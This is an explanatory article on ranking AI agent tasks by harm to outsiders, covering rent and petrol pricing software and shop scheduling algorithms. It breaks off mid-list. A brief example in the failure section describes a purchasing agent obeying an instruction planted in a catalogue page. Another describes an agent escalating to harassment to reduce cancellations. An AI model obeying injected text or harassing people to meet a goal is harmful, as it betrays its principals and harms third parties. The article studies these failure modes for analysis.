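# Sorting AI agent tasks by their effects on society before release

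## What it means to sort agent tasks by their effects on others

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that does a job by taking actions with tools, such as querying a database, sending an email, changing a price or deleting a file. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes such systems as pursuing complex goals "with limited direct supervision". Companies that release agents have to decide which jobs an agent may do alone, which need a person's approval and which are off limits. They usually decide by how much damage one mistake could do. This measure does not capture some of the best-documented harms of earlier automation, which fell on renters, shop staff and others who had no part in the decision to use the software, and which often grew as more organisations adopted it. Sorting tasks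 by such harms before release is a different exercise, with its own vocabulary.

### Tasks, deployers and immediate harm

An agent task is a job that someone delegates to an AI system that acts through tools, such as setting prices or drafting a staff rota. A deployer is an organisation that puts an agent into use or releases it to users. Shavit and colleagues divide the roles more finely into the model developer, who builds the underlying model, the system deployer, who builds and runs the system around it, and the user, who starts a session and sets its goals. For a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's software, OpenAI is the model developer and shares the role of system deployer with the company that makes the app. The customer who wants a meeting is the user.

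Immediate harm is damage traceable to one run of a task, such as a deleted file or a wrong payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* shows how companies sort tasks by it. The guide advises developers to rate each tool low, medium or high based on factors such as whether it can change data or only read it, whether its actions are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can then pause the agent for a check or pass the decision to a person. The guide's examples of high-risk actions are cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments. These criteria cover the action and the account behind it, but not who else the action affects or how many other agents are doing the same thing.

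A hypothetical software firm is about to release an agent that will set nightly room prices for hotels, draft weekly staff rotas for shops, and delete old test databases for software teams. By OpenAI's criteria, deletion is the riskiest task, because the agent needs broad permissions and the data may be unrecoverable if it deletes the wrong database. Pricing comes second. A room listed at 15 instead of 150 loses the hotel money overnight, but a clerk can correct the price in a minute. The rota comes last, since a shop manager reads the draft before anyone works a shift.

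### Who counts as an outsider

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who were not party to a decision. For agent tasks, that decision is the one to use the agent, and the parties are the deployer and the user. Here the deployer is the hypothetical firm that sells the agent, and the user is the hotel or shop chain that buys it. Hotel guests and shop staff are not parties to that decision, and neither are the tenants of a landlord who buys rent-setting software.

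A tenant has a lease with the user and a shop worker has an employment contract, but a task can still have external effects on them because these contracts don't cover everything. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* explains that a contract is incomplete when one side lacks information or cannot prove what it knows, and that whatever the contract omits is an external effect of one party on the other. For example, an employment contract that fixes the hourly wage but leaves shift times to the employer doesn't protect the worker from a change in how the employer picks those times, and the worker has no contract with the software seller.

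Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, draw the boundary in much the same place. They point out that an order placed by a manufacturer's purchasing agent changes a rival supplier's revenue and may affect the safety of workers who use the part, although neither the supplier nor the workers took part in delegating the task to the agent. The law of agency, which governs people who do business on someone else's behalf, has long dealt with such third parties. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer science's standard model of agents concentrates on the agent and its programmer or user.

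### Effects that work only through prices

Some effects on outsiders leave society as a whole no worse off, so the textbook chapter *Externalities* uses a narrower definition, in which one party's action must affect another's welfare "directly" rather than through prices. An oil refinery that pollutes a river and reduces a fishery's catch imposes a real externality. If the refinery's output only changes the price the fishery pays for oil, the effect is a pecuniary externality.

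Economists do not normally count pecuniary externalities as inefficient, and the chapter illustrates why with students choosing between law and economics. Each student who becomes an economist slightly lowers other economists' pay, and ignores this when choosing. But employers save exactly what those economists lose, so the right number of students still enters each profession. The chapter concludes that governments have no reason to restrict entry.

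That conclusion depends on competition. Suppose a hotel room costs 40 to service and normally sells for 90. If a festival fills the town and the price rises to 120, guests pay 30 more, hotels receive 30 more, and every room is still filled. Now suppose the hotels have market power, the ability to profitably hold prices above the competitive level, and they charge 120 on an ordinary night. Guests who book still transfer an extra 30 to the hotels, but a traveller who would have paid 100 stays at home and the room stands empty. That stay would have been worth 60 more than it cost to provide, a gain that the hotel and the traveller would have shared. Economists use the term supracompetitive price for a price above the one that independent competition would produce. Such a price is inefficient because it leaves rooms like this one empty.

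Even without market power, gains and losses may fail to offset each other where people cannot borrow or insure against a price change. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models another case, in which automation displaces workers, their lost wages reduce spending, and firms automate more than is efficient. This effect operates entirely through markets. It persisted in all five extensions of the model, including free entry of new firms and imperfect competition, and shrank only when owners spent part of their higher profits. This theoretical result shows that such an externality can persist, but does not measure its size.

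Anyone sorting tasks needs to check whether the market is competitive before counting a price effect as an inefficiency. Even if the effect isn't inefficient, it may be worth recording who loses, because a rent increase that nets out to zero across landlords and tenants can still take a large part of a family's income.

### Failure, cost shifting and joint effects

Agents can harm outsiders in three ways. An agent can fail, it can work as intended but shift a burden onto someone else, or many agents can each do their jobs and together produce a harmful result that none would produce alone.

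**Failure** is the most familiar of these. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's catalogue page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and pays 20 per cent above the market price on forty orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order. In an example from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for other users, while the provider cannot tell whose account is behind the traffic. Failures can also coincide. Shavit and colleagues describe a lender whose chatbot fails in 1 per cent of cases, which a few staff handle. A defect common to every copy would stop lending, because the staff could not take over the whole workload.

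**Cost shifting** happens when an agent works as intended but moves costs onto other people. A shop might buy a rota agent to match staffing closely to expected customers. If the result is short shifts announced late, staff pay more for childcare and travel, and a test for errors will find nothing wrong. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate the external harm of an agent's actions by multiplying the probability of failure by exposure, the agent's authority to act and how far an error spreads, then summing over everyone the action reaches. Read literally, their formula gives zero for an agent that never fails, however much cost it moves onto others.

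The boundary with failure is not always clear. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes an agent that is told to reduce cancellations, discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates them into harassment. The paper classes this as a failure, and the operator surely did not want harassment, but the agent did achieve the goal the operator set.

In the textbook's example of river pollution, a factory upstream has chosen the amount of labour that maximises its profit. Because the profit curve is flat at its maximum, a very small reduction in labour barely lowers the factory's profit, but it benefits the fishery downstream straight away. A shop might likewise lose very little by accepting a slightly less profitable rota that gives staff a day more notice. Where an agent causes harm by pushing one party's objective to its maximum, the first steps towards sparing outsiders may reduce that objective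 only slightly.

**Joint effects** are the hardest to see from a single run. In the textbook's traffic example, the train always takes 40 minutes and the road gets slower as more people drive. Commuters keep switching to cars until driving also takes 40 minutes and saves nobody any time, which happens when 40 per cent of them drive. Total time saved would be greatest if only 20 per cent drove, but each driver ignores the delay they cause everyone else.

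The chapter gives the same logic in symbols for villagers who rent boats to fish a lake. Let F(B) be the catch per boat when B boats are out, valued at a price of 1, c the rent of a boat and w the wage a villager could earn elsewhere. Villagers go on hiring boats until

F(B) − c = w.

The number of boats that is best for the village satisfies

F(B) − c − w + B·F′(B) = 0.

The extra term, B·F′(B), is the catch that all the other boats lose when one more is added. It is negative, so the best number of boats is smaller than the number villagers hire. An inspector could examine any single boat and find nothing wrong.

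Experiments with AI agents show a similar gap between individual and group behaviour. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was either the same for the whole group or different for each member. Both conditions used the same set of prompts overall and differed only in how the agents were grouped. With one model, Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when they shared a number and 7.25 when they did not. Yet the agents chose option A almost equally often, 160 times out of 216 with a shared number and 158 with different ones. Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed the difference in completed jobs. Another model, Haiku, did not show the effect because it chose A whatever number it received.

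*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The teams produced worse group outcomes in every environment. In a personal-assistant setting, the single agent fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Both experiments measured losses to the group itself, so they support the mechanism but don't show how much harm reaches people outside the group.

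The size of a joint effect depends on the adoption share, which is the fraction of a market or shared resource whose users rely on the same or similar agents. In a city with two hundred hotels, one hotel cannot move room prices, but half of them using the same pricing agent might.

### The three tasks in a different order

Applied to the hypothetical firm, these distinctions change the ranking.

| Agent task | Immediate harm from one mistake | Outsiders most affected | Main source of harm to them |
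|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old test databases | High: the data may be gone for good | Usually none | Failure |
| Setting nightly hotel prices | Medium: a costly night, easy to correct | Guests across the town | Joint effect, if competition weakens |
| Drafting shop rotas | Low: a manager reads the draft | Shop staff and their households | Cost shifting |

Deletion ranks first for immediate harm but last for effects on others, because the people who lose the data are normally the team that asked for the deletion. It is less certain whether rotas or pricing should rank first. Rotas affect a chain's staff whether or not any other chain uses the agent, whereas pricing has little effect on guests until a large share of hotels use it. If only a few hotels do, the order may be rotas, pricing, deletion, which is the exact reverse of the order for immediate harm. Pricing probably moves to the top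 once many hotels use the agent.

The details of a task can also change this ranking. For example, a "test" database puts outsiders at risk if it holds copies of real customer records. The new ranking is also no reason for the firm to drop the approval step for deletions, which guards against a different harm.

### What would make such a sort feasible

Ranking three invented tasks is easy, but a real company can rely on a ranking only if the necessary information is available before release, assessors agree on the labels, the labels are more accurate than chance, and the labels change decisions.

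Before release, the hypothetical firm knows what its pricing agent maximises, which hotels it plans to sell to and roughly how many rooms they have, but not how rival hotels will respond. Shavit and colleagues consider it very difficult to anticipate the net effect of agent adoption in a particular domain. Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated the harm per unreviewed action, or the rate at which errors spread, in a real deployment. The firm therefore cannot use those figures to sort tasks before release and has to rely on cruder features that it can observe.

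Agreement between assessors matters because a label should depend on the task. If one assessor rates the effects of drawing up staff rotas as high because rotas affect workers' childcare, and another rates them as low because a manager approves the rotas, the label depends on who filled in the form.

An assessor's accuracy should be compared with a sensible baseline. Someone who ordered the three tasks at random would get the right order one time in six. On a long list with few harmful tasks, a high accuracy score can mislead. If 5 tasks in 100 will seriously harm outsiders, an assessor who calls all 100 harmless is 95 per cent accurate but misses all five. Flagging 20 tasks at random would catch one of the five on average, so an assessor whose 20 flags included three of them would be doing better than chance, though the other 17 would be false alarms. The second sort should also be compared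 with the existing rating for immediate harm, because it isn't worth the work if it does no better.

Finally, the label has to lead the company to act differently, for example by delaying a release, limiting how many hotels in one town can use the agent, or building a minimum notice period into the rotas. A company can know about an effect and still do none of this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts in its corpus, but seldom found that those people were notified or could challenge the action. Companies can also have a financial reason not to act, since AI firms may profit from activities that cause social harm, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes. The hypothetical firm would earn more from its pricing agent with every hotel that signed up, including those that pushed adoption high enough to raise prices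 for guests.

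## Rent and petrol pricing software

Landlords in the United States and petrol stations in Germany have used pricing software to do the kind of job the hypothetical firm's hotel agent would do. Economists have estimated what happened to rents and petrol margins as more competitors adopted the software, so any method of sorting tasks by their effects on outsiders should be able to catch both cases.

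### How YieldStar arrived at a rent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that property managers use to run apartment buildings, for example to process payments and track vacancies. In the early 2000s companies of this kind began to offer rent recommendations as well. RealPage has never published the exact calculation behind its main pricing product, YieldStar. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, pieced together an outline from company filings, an FAQ and conference slides:

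1. The program reads the building's own records, chiefly its current rents and how many units are available.
2. From these it works out whether the rent for each type of unit should rise, fall or stay where it is.
3. It uses pooled, anonymised rent data from many sources, almost certainly including other subscribers, to estimate the price elasticity of demand, which is how sharply demand falls when the rent goes up. The elasticity determines the size of the change.
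4. The manager sees the recommended rents on a dashboard and can click "Accept Rates" or "Review Rates".

Managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90 per cent of recommendations. In a December 2024 analysis, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers repeated the Justice Department's allegation that RealPage pushed customers to switch on automatic acceptance. The department also alleged that a manager who rejected a recommendation had to give a business reason for each floor plan. Even a careful manager could only have judged whether a rent suited the building, not whether rents across the town were too high.

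RealPage owns a second product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from its main competitor in December 2017. According to the Justice Department, LRO needed less non-public data from competing landlords than YieldStar did.

It is still unclear whether the recommendations maximised each customer's profit separately or their combined profit. Suppose a landlord has 100 flats that rent for $1,500 a month and cost $1,000 a month to provide, and is considering a $20 increase that would drive away four tenants. The landlord would collect $1,920 more from the 96 who stay but lose $2,000 of profit on the four who leave, a net loss of $80 a month. But suppose one of the four moves to a building whose owner uses the same software and also makes $500 a month on each flat. That owner gains $500, so the two landlords together gain $420. A program that maximises each landlord's profit separately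 would therefore recommend keeping the rent the same, while one that maximises their combined profit would recommend the increase.

The difference between the two programs depends on how many departing tenants move to another landlord who uses the software. If only a few landlords in town use it, hardly any tenants will, and the two programs recommend almost the same rent.

Calder-Wang and Kim write the landlord's objective as

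own profit + τ × (profit of other landlords using the same software).

The landlord prices independently when τ = 0, and all users of the product price as if they were a single company when τ = 1.

### Rents in recession and recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim used annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings and 7.2 million units. They matched these to their own record of which management companies used which software, compiled from archived conference surveys, press releases and social media. Companies using the software managed 2 per cent of the units in 2006, 17 per cent in 2010 and 34 per cent in 2019. All twenty of the largest management companies used it. Adoption varied widely by city, from 3 per cent of the buildings in the data in Milwaukee to 92 per cent in Irvine, California.

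In 2009, during the recession, landlords who used pricing software charged about 3.8 per cent less than non-users with buildings of similar quality in the same city. By 2015 they charged 2.7 per cent more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. The 2009 discount fits software that responds to falling demand sooner than a manager who leaves last year's rent in place. Coordination cannot explain it, because coordination would push rents up in any year. The later premium could come from coordination or from quicker pricing, which also raises rents in a recovery.

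To separate the two explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods. If the software only made rents more responsive, users' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt it. Instead, going from no local use of the building's own product to universal use was associated with rents about 4 per cent higher in YieldStar buildings and 7 per cent higher in LRO buildings, and with occupancy 4 to 6 percentage points lower. The local share of the other product made no significant difference in these comparisons. However, the same pattern could appear if landlords' costs happened to rise where adoption did.

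The conduct test is meant to address that problem. Researchers cannot observe landlords' costs directly, so Calder-Wang and Kim first estimated how renters in ten metropolitan areas choose between buildings. From this they calculated the markup landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and the higher markup they would charge if all users of the same pricing software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two competing estimates of a landlord's cost. If a theory is correct, unexplained changes in its cost estimate should be unrelated to things that affect only the markup, such as how many similar buildings compete nearby.

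For 2009 to 2017, a model of joint profit maximisation fitted the data significantly better than a model of independent pricing, both among YieldStar users and among LRO users. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For the merged company in 2018 and 2019, the test could not distinguish full coordination from competition.

Calder-Wang and Kim caution in their conference slides that this is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". Rents can look coordinated without anyone intending it. For example, rents and demand rise together in a boom, so a crude statistical analysis can wrongly suggest that higher rents barely deter tenants. Software built on that analysis would recommend excessive rents to all its customers at once. Whether the landlords meant to coordinate matters in court, but tenants pay the same rent in both cases.

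### From $25 a month to $3.8 billion a year

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $24.9 a month to the markup on each unit in 2019. Across the 4.2 million units that use the software nationally, this comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives the same monthly total but puts the annual figure at about $1.5 billion and does not explain the difference. An annual total of $1.5 billion would require about $30 per unit a month, so the paper's inputs support the $1.26 billion figure.

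The slides that Calder-Wang and Kim presented at a Federal Trade Commission conference in the same month as the paper give $53 per unit instead, which comes from a different scenario. The $24.9 estimate assumes that YieldStar users coordinated only with each other, and that LRO users did the same. The paper's $53.1 estimate assumes that customers of both products priced as one group after the 2017 merger. The paper treats this scenario as hypothetical because the evidence suggests that RealPage kept the two products separate throughout the period studied. The slides present $53 as the main estimate without that caveat.

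| Estimate | Extra markup per unit per month | Who is assumed to coordinate | Annual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, 2019 | $24.9 | Users of the same product | $1.26 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, 2019, merged products | $53.1 | Users of both products together | $2.7 billion |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2023 | $70 | Users of the same product | $3.8 billion |

The Council's $70 is 4 per cent of rent. Its economists assumed that coordination occurred, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's research, without testing for it themselves. They then calculated what it would cost from average rents and software use in each metropolitan area. The result is much larger than $24.9, more likely because the Council used a rougher estimate of how renters respond to prices, or a different set of cities, than because rents were higher in 2023. Higher rents do not seem to explain the gap, since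 $70 at 4 per cent implies an average rent of about $1,750, close to the $1,798 in Calder-Wang and Kim's 2019 sample.

All three figures are differences between two modelled markups, so they would be zero if the landlords had priced independently. If the landlords did coordinate, the figures are probably too low, because they leave out renters in other buildings, whose landlords can charge more when competitors' rents rise.

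### The case that shared data need not raise rents

Landlords who share information may change their rents without coordinating. A manager who learns that demand across the city is strong will raise the rent, and so will others who get the same news. In the preliminary draft *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from collusion. They allow for any pattern of shared information and work out which rents are still consistent with landlords competing. Rents outside that range would need another explanation, such as landlords punishing rivals who undercut them.

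Doane, Froeb and colleagues offer a more direct challenge in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*. Citing an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, they put the effect of common RealPage adoption at roughly 1.5 per cent of rent, compared with the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. They attribute the small effect to apartment buildings being nearly full. Average US occupancy was 94.3 per cent in February 2026. In the example of the $20 increase, the tenant who wanted to move across the road might find no vacancy there, and the landlords' joint gain from raising the rent would disappear.

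Doane and colleagues also argue that the software can lower rents. A landlord who can see that rivals have empty flats has to cut prices to compete, and can raise them only when the rivals are full. *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026) models tenants arriving and leaving at random, and compares landlords who know only their own occupancy, landlords who know everyone's, and landlords who maximise joint profit. Sharing occupancy data intensified competition in the model. Doane and colleagues say better forecasts should have a similar effect, because a landlord who is more certain about future demand has less reason to keep a flat empty in the hope of a better-paying tenant. Froeb and Tschantz, who are two of Doane's three co-authors, disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

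The argument about full buildings is a good reason to expect a small effect, but a small percentage of rent still adds up across millions of homes. Doane and colleagues also make the effect look smaller than it is by comparing 1.5 per cent of *rent* with the 28 per cent rise in German petrol *margins*. Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates imply that a landlord's margin is about 30 per cent of rent, or some $550 a month, so an extra $25 is closer to 5 per cent of the margin, which is still well below the German figure.

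The claim that the software lowers rents fits the evidence less well. Calder-Wang and Kim found lower occupancy among users from 2012 onwards, and lower still where many neighbours used the same product. Better forecasts should have raised occupancy.

In annual data, it is hard to distinguish a landlord who is waiting for a better tenant from one who is holding back supply to keep rents high. Calder-Wang and Kim's test ignores waiting, which they argue matters little when leases run for a year or more. They warn against using the test in markets where timing is central, and Doane and colleagues believe that the apartment market is one of these. Daily records of when each flat was listed, repriced and let could help show why landlords leave flats empty.

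### Petrol stations in Germany

Petrol suits pricing software because, as Harrington (2024) explains, stations often change prices several times a day, which gives an outside developer room to improve on a station's own pricing rule. Many German stations adopted software from one such developer, a2i Systems. German law also requires stations to disclose their petrol prices, so software can follow a rival's prices almost as they change.

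No public record shows which petrol stations adopted pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) describe how they and two colleagues inferred adoption from how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil-price shocks and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four markers shifted abruptly within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

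Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't, for instance because they expect a good year. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. They reasoned that a head office's support for the software has little to do with conditions at any one station.

In the 2020 working paper by Assad et al., adopting pricing software raised petrol stations' margins by 9 per cent, but only where a station had local competitors. This suggests that the software affected competition, because better pricing alone should have raised margins at isolated stations too. In two-station markets, margins did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent when both did.

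The journal version reports the same pattern, but the percentages changed. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) state in the abstract of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that margins in markets with two or three stations rise only if all of them adopt, and give no percentage. Clark and Ershov, summarising the accepted version, put the average effect of adoption at about 15 per cent, and the effect in small markets where every station adopted at almost 40 per cent. The 40 per cent is not directly comparable with the 28 per cent, because it includes three-station markets and the 28 per cent covers only two-station ones.

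Once every station in a market had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that cuts its price by a cent normally gains customers until its rival matches the cut. If the rival does so within minutes, the station earns a cent less per litre and gains almost no customers, so it soon has no reason to cut prices. Prices can therefore stay high without the stations communicating. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the fuel brands or software firms in the study. They also could not observe whether competing stations used the same program.

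### The same task at different adoption shares

Neither a test of the German software at a single station nor a trial in a two-station town where only one station used it would have found anything wrong. The harm to drivers appeared when the second station also adopted the software, although it was still doing the same job. Any label given to "setting petrol prices" based on such a trial would have been wrong a few months later.

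The adoption rate that matters is often the local one. Only a fifth of German petrol stations adopted pricing software, but in a market with two stations the share can only be zero, half or all. Renters in Irvine and Milwaukee likewise faced very different conditions from the same product in the same year.

It also matters whose market share an assessor measures. Antitrust authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The US Justice Department considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In Seattle, Calder-Wang and Kim calculated an index of 61 for apartment ownership and 2,796 for the adoption of pricing software, so an assessor who looked only at landlords would have missed the high concentration in software.

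Economic conditions changed the effect too. Calder-Wang and Kim's breakdown for Seattle shows that in 2009, when few landlords used the software, it lowered rents in users' buildings because its response to falling demand outweighed a small upward effect from coordination. By 2019 both effects pushed rents up. Across their ten cities, the estimated markup from coordination roughly doubled, from $12.3 in 2011 to $24.9 in 2019, while the share of buildings run by users rose only from 21 to 25 per cent.

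A low adoption share doesn't always make a pricing task safe, either. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law review article, argues that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can raise prices in a competitive market without collusion. A rising share is still a reason to review a pricing task again.

### Settlements and new laws

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the department reached a proposed settlement with the company in November 2025. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, the terms require RealPage to stop using competitors' non-public information when the software calculates rents, remove features that limit price decreases, and avoid discussions based on non-public data at its user meetings. Doane and colleagues add that RealPage can use only data at least twelve months old and cannot model areas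 smaller than a state. They object that this prevents the use of current occupancy data, which in their model makes landlords compete harder. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement did not determine whether the software had raised rents.

Most of these terms concern features a developer can know before release, such as which data the program uses and whether it treats price cuts differently from price rises. None of them limits how many landlords in a city may use the product.

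Renters brought their own class action against RealPage and about fifty large landlords and managers. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, lists a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies, which are landlords and managers and do not include RealPage, deny all the allegations. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court's approval appears in a filing of 15 October 2026, and quotes a legal expert's view that it is "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. The fund equals about three and a half months of the $105 million that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate renters pay each month, although a settlement also reflects each side's chances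 of losing at trial.

State attorneys general have brought separate cases, beginning with Washington, DC, in November 2023 and Arizona in February 2024. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, the states' litigation and the litigation against other software providers, such as Yardi, were still under way in February 2026.

New York and California have also passed laws. New York's, in force since December 2025, prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting data from several landlords, analysing it and recommending rents or other terms. Doane and colleagues note that RealPage is challenging that law on constitutional grounds. California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to every industry. It forbids using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others into adopting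 the prices such an algorithm recommends. A developer could check a rent-setting product against New York's definition before release, because that law specifies a task and a way of doing it. California's law depends largely on the conduct around the software, so the developer would find it harder to predict whether its customers' behaviour might amount to an agreement.

### What developers could have known

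RealPage's customers began adopting YieldStar more than ten years after a similar dispute over airline fares. In December 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected the airlines' fares and distributed them by computer. Airlines could file fares with future start dates, and the department alleged that they used these filings to negotiate. One airline would file an increase due to start in a few weeks, wait to see whether its rivals matched it, and withdraw or postpone it if they did not. Because the airline had not yet charged the higher fare, a failed proposal cost it nothing. The airlines settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlements, completed in 1994, largely ended the practice of filing fares with future start dates.

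Someone assessing YieldStar in 2005 could have learned from this case that a shared computer system can help competitors raise prices together, even when its official purpose is only to handle data. The resemblance was partial, because the airlines could read each other's proposed fares, whereas YieldStar's customers supplied data and received recommendations. The precedent was a good reason to investigate what the recommendations maximised, but it could not have shown that rents would rise.

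The developers of the German software had more information available to them. Clark and Ershov cite papers from 2015 in which the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, and separately Salil Mehra, warned that pricing algorithms could weaken competition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published a report on algorithms and collusion in 2017, the year the petrol software spread. The developers could also have used a map to count the places where two or three stations competed only with each other.

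Even so, nobody could have been confident about the outcome. Clark and Ershov find no consensus among theorists on whether pricing algorithms lead to coordination, since different algorithms and combinations of them can make markets more or less competitive. A developer's incentives are also uncertain. Calder-Wang and Kim cite Harrington's argument that a software seller should recommend competitive prices, because high ones could put off new customers. They reply that recommendations which become more profitable as more landlords join could help the seller keep existing customers. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before use and flag any that punish price cuts, much as researchers now do in experiments with AI pricing agents.

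The future adoption share was the hardest thing to predict. In 2006 YieldStar covered about 1 per cent of the units in Calder-Wang and Kim's data, and a forecast that the two leading products would together reach a third of them might have seemed exaggerated. After release, RealPage could track the share much better than researchers working from archived web pages, because it had the customer list. It also knew in advance about the largest single jump, in 2017, when its share of units in the data rose from 17 to 31 per cent, almost entirely because it bought LRO.

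## Staff and crew scheduling software

The harm from staff scheduling software falls on a company's own workers and their families, so it depends less on how many competitors use the software than the harm from pricing software does. Most of the evidence comes from American shops and restaurants. At Southwest Airlines, by contrast, the harm came from the failure of a crew scheduling system in December 2022.

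### From a sales forecast to a shift

Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, describe how a retailer typically builds a weekly schedule:

1. The finance department looks up the store's sales or customer traffic in the same week of the previous year. A proprietary formula adjusts the figure for business trends and the weather.
2. A further formula converts expected sales into hours of labour, which become the store's budget for the week.
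3. The software gives hours to full-time staff first and divides the rest among part-timers, according to when they have said they are available.
4. A store manager edits the draft and publishes it.

Part-timers usually offer more hours than the store needs, so the software spreads a small number of hours across many people. At the clothing chain Gap, which Williams and colleagues studied, only 5 per cent of shop-floor staff worked full time. Staff could generally rule out times when they couldn't work, but often had no other say over when they worked.

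Most of these algorithms descend from research on scheduling factory machines. Unlike a machine, an hourly worker loses pay when a shift is cancelled. Suppose a shop schedules an extra six-hour shift at $11.60 an hour, and rain then keeps customers away. If the shop keeps the shift, it spends $69.60 on labour it doesn't need. If it cancels that morning, the worker loses that pay, perhaps after paying a childminder. The shop could have covered the loss with earnings from busy days, which is harder for a worker whose rent is due that week.

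Other practices shift the same risk less visibly. A worker on an on-call shift must keep the day free and learns a few hours beforehand whether there is any paid work. If customers come at lunchtime and again after office hours, a split shift with an unpaid gap matches demand most closely. Short notice lets the employer wait for a better forecast but gives the worker less time to arrange childcare or a second job.

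### Surveys of shop and restaurant workers

Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at 80 large American retail and food chains in 2016 and 2017. About two-thirds received their schedules less than two weeks ahead, and a third less than one week ahead. In the previous month, 26 per cent worked an on-call shift, 14 per cent had a shift cancelled, and half worked a "clopening", closing the premises at night and opening them the next morning. Hours in a worker's longest and shortest weeks differed by 32 per cent on average.

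Workers with unstable schedules were worse off on every measure of wellbeing in the survey. After adjusting for pay, household income, age and other characteristics, Schneider and Harknett estimated that 64 per cent of those with a cancelled shift were psychologically distressed, compared with 43 per cent of those without one. The figures were 82 and 72 per cent for poor sleep, and 43 and 26 per cent for unhappiness. Schedules were more strongly associated with all three outcomes than hourly wages were.

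Lost income accounts for only part of this. According to Schneider and Harknett's 2018 working paper on the same survey, conflict between work and home explains much more of the association than household finances do. The paper also cites an experiment in which workers would give up 20 per cent of their wages for a more predictable schedule. At the survey's average wage of $11.60, that would be about $2.30 an hour, although the people in the experiment may have had different jobs and needs from those surveyed.

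The most consistent finding is a link between unstable schedules and poor sleep. In *Losing sleep over work scheduling?*, Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe (2020) analysed a later sample of more than 16,000 workers and found that most kinds of unstable schedule were more strongly linked to poor sleep than having a pre-school child or working regular nights.

These surveys cannot show by themselves that schedules caused the harm. People with poor health or complicated lives may end up in the jobs with the worst schedules. The researchers also recruited through Facebook advertisements, which might attract workers with a grievance. To check, they ran pairs of advertisements with opposite messages, such as loving and hating one's job, and found similar relationships in both groups. *Unstable hours, unequal health* (2026) uses the government's Current Population Survey and also suggests that volatile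 hours may be a health risk.

There is less evidence on workers' children. Harknett and Schneider (2020), in *Precarious Work Schedules And Population Health*, report that parents with unpredictable schedules rely on more complicated and informal childcare, and that their young children have more behavioural problems. *Maternal exposure to work schedule unpredictability and child behavior* notes that earlier research mostly concerned night work or inflexible hours. The effect on family life is easier to document. In a survey of Gap staff, 56 per cent of fathers and 39 per cent of mothers had cancelled something important to their child in the previous three months because of their work schedule.

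### Whether Gap needed unstable schedules

A randomised trial at Gap provides stronger evidence and also tested whether the company gained anything from unstable schedules. It ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago, with 19 in the treatment group and 9 in the control group. Three of the treatment stores had helped to develop the changes and were not randomly assigned.

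Just before the trial, Gap told all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts. The trial therefore tested five further changes:

- standard start and finish times for shifts;
- more regular days and times for each employee;
- an informal promise of at least 20 hours a week for a core group;
- a phone app for swapping shifts;
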